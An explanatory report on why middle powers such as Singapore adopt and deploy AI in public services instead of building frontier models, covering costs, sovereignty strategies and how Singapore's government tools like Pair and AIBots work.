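# How middle powers use AI in public services instead of building frontier models

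## Which countries are middle powers, and what choices do they face in AI?

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. Governments everywhere else want to use these models in tax offices, hospitals and factories, but almost none could afford to build a competing one. Most buy or adapt foreign models, and they have to decide how much of the infrastructure behind AI they need to own.

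Many of these countries are called middle powers. In diplomacy, a middle power is a state with real economic or political weight that cannot match the great powers. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want a say in how the world develops, uses and governs it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation, adds a lower limit. Its middle powers cannot develop frontier AI but, unlike the least developed states, have industry and a working bureaucracy that AI could transform.

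The term "middle power" fits Southeast Asia loosely. Indonesia has about 285 million people and had a national income of $1,407 billion in 2025, according to World Bank figures in Thairath's *World Bank Reports Thailands Strong Economic Base in ASEAN* (2026). Singapore has about 6 million people and an income of $502 billion, and is one of the richest places in the world per head. Laos has roughly 8 million people and an income of $17 billion. The Asia Power Index (2026) of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores 27 countries and territories on measures such as military strength, economic ties and diplomatic influence. Singapore (26.9 points) scores higher than Indonesia (21.7). The index classes both among its thirteen middle powers and Laos (7.0) among its eleven minor powers.

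Neither size nor wealth alone determines whether a country is a middle power. Liu (2026), who works on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, writes of "so-called middle powers" and includes major, small and non-great powers among them. This loose definition is the useful one for AI because Singapore and Indonesia face the same choice despite having little else in common. Laos faces it too, but has far less money and far fewer engineers to carry out its decision.

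The choice has become a theme of summit speeches. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to make sure they are not "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers", according to *Carney’s Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026). Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.

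### The layers of AI, and who leads them

An AI service depends on several industries. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip designer NVIDIA, described them at the same Davos meeting as a "five-layer cake", according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. From the bottom up, the layers are energy, chips, data centres, models and applications.

Energy comes first because data centres consume so much of it. According to Chatham House, the power needed to train a frontier model doubles every year. China is adding supply fastest, with its solar capacity rising from 609 gigawatts in 2023 to 887 in 2024. The United States has relied on fossil fuels to meet rising demand. Among middle powers, the Gulf states have the advantage of cheap fuel, and the cold climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland cut the cost of cooling.

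No single country controls the production of the specialised chips that AI runs on. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. NVIDIA designs the leading chips in the United States, and TSMC in Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced circuits. Each of these firms operates at a chokepoint, a stage of production with so few suppliers that they can block everyone else. The United States also protects its lead with export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods, software or technology to foreigners.

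The United States has a wide lead in data centres. Chatham House counts well over 5,000 there and just over 400 in China. Counting buildings is a crude measure, since one new site can hold more chips than dozens of old ones, but most countries also depend almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing (renting machines over the internet).

American companies also produce the most powerful models, with Chinese developers as their main rivals (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Companies elsewhere, including Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, build models with backing from their home governments, but they do not lead the field.

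Applications are the top layer, and include chatbots that answer questions about pensions and software that helps radiologists read scans. It's hard to name a leader at this layer. American companies have adopted AI widely and have far more private money behind them. Chatham House judges that China's tighter hold on its technology sector makes diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and its institutions, more efficient. A middle power can do serious work at this layer with things it already has, such as hospitals, public records and civil servants who know where the delays are.

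### What a government buyer needs to know

Much of what a government is buying depends on two technical distinctions, the first of which is between training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text and other data. This happens before the public uses the model, and at the frontier it takes a vast data centre. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer costs little, but the cost recurs with every request for as long as the service lasts.

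Deployment means putting an existing model to work in a real service. A ministry can do this without any frontier training, but it needs a steady supply of inference and should expect the bill to grow as more people use the service. Engineers can also train a finished model a little further on local material, such as Thai legal texts, for a small fraction of the original cost. The organization that trains a model largely determines which languages it handles well and how it treats sensitive subjects, but the one that runs the inference handles citizens' data and can stop the service.

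The other distinction is between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Buyers get the newest systems without having to maintain hardware, but the provider, or the provider's government, can withdraw access. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced it would extend its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the order, as Winter-Levy recounts.

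Hosted models also raise privacy concerns. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad. Keeping data in a domestic data centre therefore does not avoid American law if an American company runs the centre. Chatham House finds that even close American allies share this worry, and that it is pushing countries towards domestic compute and open-source models.

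Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. If a ministry does this, nobody can take its copy back, and its data can stay on site. But the ministry has to find the machines and the people to run them, and it usually accepts a model somewhat behind the best. How much it gives up depends on what Winter-Levy calls the frontier premium, which is how far the best systems are ahead of the open or cheap ones a buyer could use instead.

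Countries that use foreign open-weight models also depend on the developer, who may choose not to publish the next version. Chatham House still rates reliance on foreign open models as significantly better than reliance on foreign proprietary ones for AI in the public interest, and the Tony Blair Institute sees openness as a rare source of leverage for countries that will never own frontier models. Preferring open models seems right where continuity matters most. It is less clearly right for tasks that need the strongest model available, and a sensible buyer will probably choose differently for a health-records system than for a tool that drafts press releases.

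### Five strategies

Winter-Levy describes governments that want to have their own models, pool resources, control a chokepoint or adopt AI faster, and a few that bet on new technical directions. Chatham House offers four options: specialise, align, share or hedge. Combined, the two lists give five recurring strategies.

One option is to build sovereign models. Sovereign AI means AI whose models, data or compute a state can control, or keep running without foreign consent. South Korea has the greatest ambitions. In June 2025 it announced a $75 billion investment, and the plan's lead strategist called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible* concludes that full-stack sovereignty is structurally infeasible for almost any country because the supply chain crosses too many borders,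 and Chatham House says it is infeasible even for the United States and China. South Korea's investment is also small next to the $500 billion budget of Stargate, a single American data-centre programme. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) is less pessimistic. It concludes from India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

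**Middle powers can pool resources with others.** Germany's AI strategy, published in 2018 and one of the first by any country, refers to AI "Made in Germany" or "Made in Europe". Its plans rely on the European Union, which is putting €20 billion, roughly a twentieth of Stargate's budget, into a shared network of computing centres called AI Factories. No member state could build such a network alone, yet European governments still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud services and frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually, but that together they can keep some freedom to choose.

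A middle power can seek leverage in the AI supply chain. Every maker of advanced chips needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, which gives the Netherlands leverage that few countries of its size have. But nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. A country can also lose a strong position before it recognises its value. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, and Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom.

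Singapore is the clearest case of a country choosing to adopt AI quickly. Its National AI Strategy 2.0, with more than S$1 billion (about US$785 million) of public money, aims to triple the country's pool of AI specialists to 15,000 and spread AI among small firms and individual workers, according to *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. This approach is a bet that models near the frontier are good enough for most purposes, as Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) puts it, so that how a country uses them matters more than who made them.

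A middle power can **align with one great power**, as the UAE has with the United States. The UAE will host OpenAI's first Stargate site abroad, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and gets privileged access to American technology in return for its capital and cheap energy. Chatham House treats this as alignment from a position of strength, but also as a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to supply the technology for years. Hass (2025) argues in *US-China AI Competition* that exclusive alignment would be dangerous for Southeast Asia, which trades heavily with both the United States and China, and would narrow the region's options.

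Hardly any government follows only one of these strategies. The UAE has tied itself to American suppliers but also tries to build its own models, which is why Joshi studies it as a case of sovereign AI. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, invests in Arabic models. The kingdom also signs large deals with American firms, while China's Huawei supports the Saudi government's use of the cloud. Singapore adopts AI built elsewhere, but it also pays for SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and it has made itself useful to the global industry with more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables.

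Chatham House classes both Singapore and Japan as hedging, which means keeping working ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either. Google and Amazon have committed large sums to Singapore, while Alibaba tests products there and Huawei has run a cloud and AI laboratory since 2019. In July 2025, eleven months before the American suspension, RSIS published a question from a developer in the region: "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?"

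Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends a broadly similar mix to middle powers as a whole, with governments running weaker models at home and signing several separate import deals for the best ones. This takes skilled buyers who can make American, Chinese and domestic systems work together, and a country that deals with every side may be distrusted by all of them. Singapore can manage these difficulties, but many of its neighbours will struggle to.

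### Six Southeast Asian countries compared

Six countries in the region count as middle powers on Lowy's index and have some national policy on AI. The highest income per head among them is about seventeen times the lowest. Ang (2026), in *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines to upper-middle-income status*, reports the figures for Vietnam and the Philippines, and DG Trésor, the French Treasury, gives the one for Malaysia. The other three figures are the national totals in Thairath divided by population.

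| Country | Population | Income per head, 2025 | Main AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 million | about $82,000 | National AI Strategy 2.0 (2023): specialists, small firms, public services |
| Malaysia | 36 million | about $12,400 | National AI Office, opened in December 2024; drive for foreign investment in data centres and chips |
| Thailand | 72 million | about $7,900 | National strategy for 2022–2027: public services, ambition to be a regional hub |
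| Vietnam | 101 million | $4,970 | 2021 strategy to reach the top four in Southeast Asia by 2030; AI law in force since March 2026 |
| Indonesia | 285 million | about $4,900 | National strategy with five public-sector priorities; Sahabat-AI open models for local languages |
| Philippines | 116 million | $4,850 | National AI roadmap, revised in 2024 |

Vietnam and the Philippines entered the World Bank's upper-middle-income group only in July 2026. The group covers incomes from $4,636 to $14,375 per person, a range wide enough to include five of the six countries, so membership is a poor guide to what any of them can spend. Malaysia is near the top of the range and could leave the group within a few years.

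A country's official AI policy is a poor guide to how much AI it uses. The news site Seasia reported in July 2025 that Indonesia and Vietnam had the region's highest rates of AI adoption, at around 42%, ahead of Thailand at 39%. Its references lead to surveys of online sellers, so these are not national rates, but they suggest that sellers in Indonesia and Vietnam were using AI without waiting for government policy. The Philippines, by contrast, had what Seasia calls the region's fastest supercomputer dedicated to AI, at a laboratory in Makati, but very little AI in its government offices, schools or clinics.

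## Why would a country use AI rather than build the most advanced models?

Singapore committed S$1 billion (US$785 million) to its 2023 AI strategy, a serious commitment for such a small country. In the third quarter of 2026, the same amount would have paid for about a week of one American company's computing.

### What it costs to compete

That company is Anthropic, which published its finances in October 2026 before selling shares. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its first prospectus also listed signed contracts for between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure, lasting up to twenty years, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.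 An amended version a week later raised the total to $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

The data centres are as far out of reach. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. A related Epoch AI model estimates that buying and running such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year, spread over its life. The large American cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

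| Item | Cost | Multiple of Singapore's $785 million |
|---|---|---|
| Owning and running a one-gigawatt data centre for a year | $8.5 billion | 11 |
| Building and equipping that data centre | $38 billion | 48 |
| A year of Anthropic's compute, at the rate of late 2026 | about $40 billion | 51 |
| Capital spending by the large cloud companies, 2026 | $770 billion | 980 |
| Anthropic's compute commitments, November 2026 | $895.4 billion | 1,140 |

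These multiples overstate the gap, partly because Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve paying customers, an expense that a government could skip if it only wanted to train a model. Public money is also a small part of what goes into AI in Singapore. According to RSIS, Amazon's cloud business alone is investing S$12 billion there by 2028, twelve times the strategy's budget. But that budget also has to cover training people and helping small firms, so well under $785 million would be left for a model.

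The computing capacity needed to match the largest sites also keeps growing. The largest AI data center operating in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is more electricity than San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, by the time a country had spent three years matching today's record, the new record would be about 35 times higher.

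Richer middle powers could pay for a site or two, but they would then run short of electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts of AI demand would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's.

### What a buyer gains by waiting

The price of using AI is falling about as sharply as the cost of leading the field is rising. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

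One of their examples is an exam of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on it at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

Suppose a tax office wants AI to answer a million enquiries a year, each as hard as one of those questions. At 30 cents each, the bill would be $300,000. If the office waited a year and the price fell at the average rate, it would pay about $23,000. At the price buyers reached in eighteen months, it would pay $400.

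The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after a company first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold a year. An office therefore saves much more by waiting to buy a new capability than by waiting to buy one that is already two years old.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by a team at MIT, finds a slower decline in price, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, which would leave the tax office paying $30,000 to $60,000 after a year. Running a service also costs more than the model's answers, since someone has to check the work and fix mistakes, and those costs probably fall much more slowly.

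Nils Lehr, a reader of the Epoch estimate, raised a different objection, that investors are subsidising the prices. That's a reasonable worry, but Anthropic's accounts suggest the subsidy is small, at least in its case. Rijo reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, so prices about 3% higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought just as much.

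Still, a government should not always wait for fees to fall. Suppose each AI answer saves a tax official five minutes, worth $2.50 at $30 an hour. By waiting a year, the office would save $277,000 in fees but lose $2.5 million worth of staff time. It should start now and pay less as fees fall.

Falling prices are a much stronger argument against building. Instead of spending heavily to match today's best model, a state could wait a year and rent the same performance for around a thirteenth of today's price. It might even avoid a licence fee, because the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of capabilities since January 2026.

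### The historical argument

A country benefits from cheap access to AI only if it puts the technology to use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that using new technologies has mattered more in the past than inventing them. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving and which almost every industry can use.

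Ding argues against leading-sector theory, an older view that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries and collecting the profits before its rivals catch up. George Modelski and William Thompson set out a version of it in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). A government that believed this about AI would want a national champion at the frontier, even if it was unlikely to succeed.

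Ding argues that the largest gains from a technology come later and spread across the whole economy, so they go to the country that uses it most widely. Wide use depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, professional bodies and technical standards that produce large numbers of competent ordinary engineers.

The late nineteenth century is one of Ding's main cases. Germany led the most advanced science-based industry of the time, and by 1914 its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, from guns to sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, whose professional societies agreed on standard parts.

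He makes a similar argument about Japan, whose companies led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Instead, the United States spread computers through more of its economy, helped by a much larger supply of software engineers.

A new technology can take decades to raise productivity, as electricity did. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Productivity did not jump until the 1920s. Early adopters had replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

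Falling AI prices may not be enough for a country to benefit quickly from AI. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI is getting cheaper 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century to 1973. But the factories that were slow to benefit from electricity were held back by their layout and habits, which cheaper motors would not have changed.

Ding's theory also fits Singapore less well than its supporters sometimes suggest. He set out to explain how great powers overtake one another, using only three industrial revolutions. The countries that gained most from spreading a technology also made much of it themselves. Britain built steam engines, and the United States had Edison, Westinghouse and later IBM. None of these countries resembles a state that imports nearly everything. American mills also owned their motors, while a ministry that uses a hosted model only rents it.

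Defenders of the leading-sector view can add that the AI industry is unusually concentrated. *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* (Low, 2025) notes that NVIDIA alone had more than 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips in 2023. And if AI speeds up AI research, an early lead could compound in a way that a lead in dyes never did. I find this the more serious challenge to Ding, but it gives a middle power little reason to try to build frontier models. A country with a fiftieth of one company's annual compute budget won't capture the leader's profits, even if they turn out to be enormous.

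### Singapore's stated reasons

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, told an AI safety conference in May 2026 that Singapore "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She added that countries like hers may never control the frontier.

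She argued just as clearly that Singapore could not ignore AI, because a country short of people and land needs the productivity more than most. Her plan is to compete on trust. Hospitals, banks and transport operators will only build AI into important systems if they believe those systems are safe, so a country that can test and govern AI well should attract the companies and researchers who want to use it there.

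Singapore's government has chosen to concentrate on logistics, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and finance. Together they make up more than 40% of the economy, according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way*. Singapore is already strong in all four, so better tools for them should bring benefits sooner than building a new industry would.

Singapore still funds research. In January 2026 it announced a separate fund of more than S$1 billion for public AI research over five years (The Star, *Singapore pours US$786mil into race to become AI powerhouse*, 2026). That is about US$157 million a year, or the cost of a day and a half of Anthropic's compute.

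It is less certain that other countries can copy Singapore. GovInsider calls its steps easy to replicate. Low thinks Singapore's wealth, efficiency and position between the great powers are exceptional. Low's view seems closer to the truth for a country like Laos or even the Philippines.

### Where the argument is weak

Buying AI is easier than reorganising an office around it, and adoption can stall after the purchase. In The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan describes how a cheap pilot can become expensive at full scale, by which time the agency's data and routines may depend on one supplier. Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, counts 70 AI centres of excellence in Singapore, and Low counts more than 200 deployments, but neither official figure measures how much any service improved.

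Another worry is that the profits go abroad. Foreign companies do collect the fees, and Chan expects a two-tier market in which only those who pay a premium get the best models. So far, though, prices have fallen so fast that competition must have passed most of the savings to buyers. A country that built its own model would still send money abroad, because the builder would have to buy NVIDIA's chips. A good model also doesn't guarantee an income. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

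The loss of skill is harder to dismiss. A state that only buys AI may end up with nobody who can tell a good system from a bad one or spot a misleading sales pitch. Teo herself said that public institutions need enough technical understanding to ask the right questions, and "if we do not, we are sunk". She also warned about relying on systems that a country cannot fully inspect. Part of her answer is a scheme to accredit independent AI testers, so that hospitals and companies know whose checks to trust. Testing reveals a good deal about how models fail but less about why, because many of the causes lie in training data that only the developer has seen.

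### The case for building anyway

This is the best reason to train a national model, and India and Germany are trying it. In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a language model for the country, with the use of 4,096 NVIDIA H100 chips for six months. In early 2026 Sarvam released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. In Germany, Soofi (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) brings together universities, research institutes and start-ups, with about €20 million from the federal economics ministry.

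People who have trained a model know what went into it and which shortcuts they took, so they can explain its failures to a regulator and question a foreign supplier with some authority. A ministry that uses an open-weight model from abroad controls its own copy, but usually has no access to the training data or the engineers who understand the model. A national model can also put local languages first, and no foreign government can order its developer to cut off the country's ministries.

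Neither project competes at the frontier, although GovInsider describes Sarvam's work as a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, about 400 times what India lent Sarvam. In July 2026 the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 released a model that anyone can download, with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 27 times as many as Sarvam's largest. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to quality, but an Indian ministry choosing purely on performance would have little reason to pick the domestic model, except perhaps for Indian languages.

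That is a poor return if the aim is to win customers, but it looks cheap as a way to train people and keep a fallback. Soofi's €20 million is about 3% of what Singapore set aside for its 2023 strategy. Making ministries use a weaker model to justify having built it would be a mistake, because they would lose the gains from wide use that made buying attractive.

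## How does a government put AI to work in public services?

Someone has to connect a rented model to a tax office's documents, staff and rules before it is useful to the office. Governments use AI in three ways, which differ mainly in who can catch a mistake.

| Type of use | Example | Who can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for officials | An assistant drafts a letter | The official, before anyone outside sees it |
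| Services for citizens | A chatbot explains a grant | Often only the citizen, who may not know the rules |
| Systems that decide cases | Software approves or refuses a claim | The agency, usually after the person complains |

Singapore began with tools for officials. Its general assistant reached every public officer in 2023, while a chatbot to guide the public across government agencies entered testing only in August 2026. According to GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI*, the government chose this order to test its systems where the stakes were lower.

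### What Singapore's officials use

The general assistant is Pair, which works much like ChatGPT. Open Government Products, a software team inside the Singapore government, tried it with seven agencies in the second quarter of 2023 and opened it to all public officers in the third. Officers use it to write, analyse documents and code. They can also apply one instruction to thousands of documents at once or turn a meeting recording into minutes. Some officers work on computers that the government keeps off the internet for security, so the team built a version that answers by e-mail.

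Most officers use AI only for basic tasks such as search and rewriting, according to Open Government Products' *Pair*. The team wants them to use it for their core work, and a few agencies do. Singapore General Hospital used Pair to build an assistant that helps doctors apply guidelines on antibiotics before surgery, and the building regulator uses Pair to review construction firms' reports. Eight people worked on Pair in the latest quarter reported. Infrastructure took up about three-quarters of the spending.

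AIBots lets an officer build a chatbot for one task, such as answering questions about travel policy, in about fifteen minutes and without writing code. The officer names the bot, writes its instructions and uploads the documents it should draw on. Singapore's digital ministry told Parliament that officers had built more than 20,000 of these bots by November 2025, many of them for questions about staff rules, budgets and procurement (MDDI, 2025).

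Other tools handle speech and paperwork. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds most of the government's shared software. Its *Building better, faster* (2026) describes Transcribe, which turns recordings into text using speech recognition adapted to Singapore, and AISAY, which extracts information from documents in a form other software can use. By 2024, AI was writing about 15,000 call summaries a month in the call centres for the social ministry's hotlines, according to GovInsider's *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good*. Agents no longer have to write up those calls, and the ministry can see what people are calling about.

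### One request, step by step

Suppose a resident e-mails an agency to ask whether a home-repair grant covers a wheelchair ramp. The officer who replies uses an AIBot that a colleague has loaded with the grant's rules.

The officer starts by logging in on a government device. AIBots works only inside the government network, according to GovTech's *AIBots*. Officers can open Pair only on approved laptops and iPads with a VPN, an encrypted connection to that network.

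The sensitivity of the data also determines which AI agencies may use. Both tools accept material up to "Restricted" and "Sensitive (Normal)", which are low tiers on the government's two scales, one for state secrets and one for information about people and companies. According to MDDI's *Regulations on Input Prompts for Large Language Models* (2024), the most sensitive data and applications stay off the internet entirely. Agencies may use open-source models on sensitive data, but only on government servers. For less sensitive data, they may use commercial models under contracts that stop the provider from keeping the data and limit its use in training. The ministry confirmed in July 2026 that this approach still applies.

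The government also checks automatically for sensitive data and shows on-screen reminders, but much still depends on the officer. The officer should probably remove the resident's name and address before pasting in the e-mail, since the bot can answer the question without them.

The system then looks for the relevant rules. A language model has no access to an agency's internal documents unless someone supplies them, so AIBots uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When the colleague uploaded the grant rules, the system split them into short passages and stored each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the officer's question into numbers in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers match most closely, and adds them to the question.

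This step can fail without anyone noticing. According to GovTech, AIBots handled tables and images poorly as of April 2025, so the bot may miss the grant's payment limits if they are in a table. If the agency changes the grant and nobody uploads the new rules, the bot will keep answering from the old ones.

The model receives the question, the passages and the colleague's instructions, and writes an answer. It is much more likely to get the rules right when it has the right passage, but it can still misread them or fill a gap with a guess. GovTech offers agencies a filter called LionGuard 2, which looks for harmful or offensive text in Singapore's mix of languages (Thian, *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*). The filter would not catch a polite but wrong answer about wheelchair ramps.

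The officer is therefore responsible for checking the answer. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in May that officers "remain responsible for the replies they draft", even with help from AI. An officer who knows the grant can check the answer in a minute, but a new recruit may have to read the rules, in which case the bot saves little time.

Finally, the system keeps a record. Pair's outside model providers don't log what officers type, according to Open Government Products' *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI*, but the government has good reason to keep its own logs. If the resident later complains, a full log would let the agency see whether the error came from the rules the bot found, the model's reading of them or the officer's check. *What does the LLM Stack offer?* describes an early design for the government's shared AI platform in which logging is on by default.

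### Why one agency builds the shared parts

Every agency that wanted such a system would need most of the same parts, which is the main argument for building them once. Otherwise, according to the LLM Stack design, each team would have to clear legal agreements, set up secure servers and show that it complied with the government's IT rules before using OpenAI's models, for example. A developer can build a prototype quickly, but these tasks are slow and nearly the same for a housing agency as for a museum.

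GovTech has grown from 1,800 employees when it started in 2016 to 3,900 now, and it places about 1,600 of them in other agencies, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*. Its newest shared platform, Platform.AI, provides models, data controls and monitoring to agencies that build their own tools.

The shared layer also makes it easier to change models. An agency's software sends its request to the layer in a standard form, and a setting determines which model handles it. When a better or cheaper model appears, engineers change the setting without changing the software. Pair started with models from OpenAI and Google in 2023, then moved to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the third quarter of 2024 and later to Claude Sonnet 4, while officers kept using the same tool.

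Changing the setting is easy, but a bot that worked well with one model may become long-winded or miss an exception with another, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Open Government Products built a set of tests, Pair Rome, to measure answer quality in the context of Singapore's public service. Testing 20,000 bots that officers built in their spare moments would be much harder, and their owners may not notice that anything has changed.

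GovInsider describes Pair as a sovereign tool because the government controls where the data goes and can replace the model. That stretches the meaning of "sovereign", because the models GovInsider names are American and GovTech's cloud for government services runs on commercial providers. Singapore can switch from one American company to another without much trouble, but switching would not protect it from a US government order that covered all of them.

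Australia has built a similar layer but leaves more to its agencies. Its Model Brokerage, which GovAI's *What is the Model Brokerage service?* compares to a switchboard, gives federal agencies one connection to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others. To join, an agency needs a low-risk use, a senior official accountable for it and a technical lead. The agency then builds its own application, adds its own filters and assesses the risks itself.

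The Australian design gives agencies with good engineers more freedom but offers the rest less help, although the government provides separate apps for staff. By default the switchboard records only the time, the model and the amount of text, so an agency that wanted to trace a wrong answer would need to keep its own logs or request fuller ones in advance. Agencies may also have to wait for the newest models, because the government first negotiates to have them hosted in Australia.

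### What agencies give up

Singapore's agencies accept more central control in return for finished tools. In 2025 AIBots ran on OpenAI's models, and an officer who wanted a different model, or needed to upload more highly classified documents, had to wait for GovTech to add the feature. According to GovTech's *Getting Started*, bots that cover health and safety, legal matters, critical infrastructure or security need approval from a central group. Creators also have to submit test results before sharing any bot widely. These rules seem reasonable for a bot that gives legal advice, but they may discourage people from improving small bots.

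Some agencies build their own tools anyway. HTX, the technology agency for Singapore's police, civil defence and other security services, has its own AI tools, including a chatbot called Teammate that, like Pair, drafts e-mails and summarises documents. HTX acknowledges that data-security rules can make such tools hard for its officers to use. An agency that handles criminal records probably needs its own arrangements, even if that means paying for a second chatbot.

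GovTech seems unsure how much to keep building. In May 2026 its chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said it was evaluating commercial assistants for ordinary officers because the market was moving so fast, according to GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore's platform helps agencies find the right tools*. Two months later GovTech began a restructuring that will affect 7% to 9% of its staff over two years, with 93 officers leaving in the first phase, according to AsiaOne's *GovTech shake-up to affect up to 9% of workforce* (2026). If officers switch to commercial assistants, the shared layer will matter more than Pair, because the government will still need somewhere to control data and access.

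Officers are getting more freedom to write software themselves. Someone with no training can now describe a program to an AI tool and get working code. GovTech lets them run and test the result in a protected space called Rabbit Deploy. In GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*, GovTech's chief technology officer, Chang Sau Sheong, said this had "opened up a Pandora's box" because people may not understand what they are building. Chang wants agencies to classify code by sensitivity, as they already do with data, and GovTech uses an AI reviewer to look for security flaws. Simple programs do well in Rabbit Deploy, but complex ones still need professional engineers.

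### Services for citizens

GovTech's older platform for the public, VICA, runs the chatbots on more than 60 agencies' websites, according to GovTech's *AI and Data in Singapore's Government*. But people have to know which agency to ask, and someone who has just lost a job may need help from several.

The new chatbot, Chat.gov.sg, is meant to fix this. Three public bodies built it with OpenAI, and it summarises information from official websites to point people towards schemes that may suit them. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* tells users not to enter personal details and warns that the chatbot cannot assess eligibility, make decisions or submit applications. GovTech and the Public Service Division, which oversees the civil service, say the chatbot does not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information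 more accessible* (2026).

Malaysia released a public chatbot earlier, in August 2025, as a test version in its government app, MyGOV. When the technology site SoyaCincau tried it, the chatbot made several factual mistakes, including one about the communications minister's background (Wong, 2026, *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong*). The government disabled it that month. A new version appeared almost a year later and still got some answers wrong in the site's tests, though these were a journalist's spot checks and don't give an error rate. After the first failure, Wong suggested that the chatbot should decline questions outside its scope. That is sensible, because a service that helps people renew a licence doesn't need to answer questions about ministers' careers.

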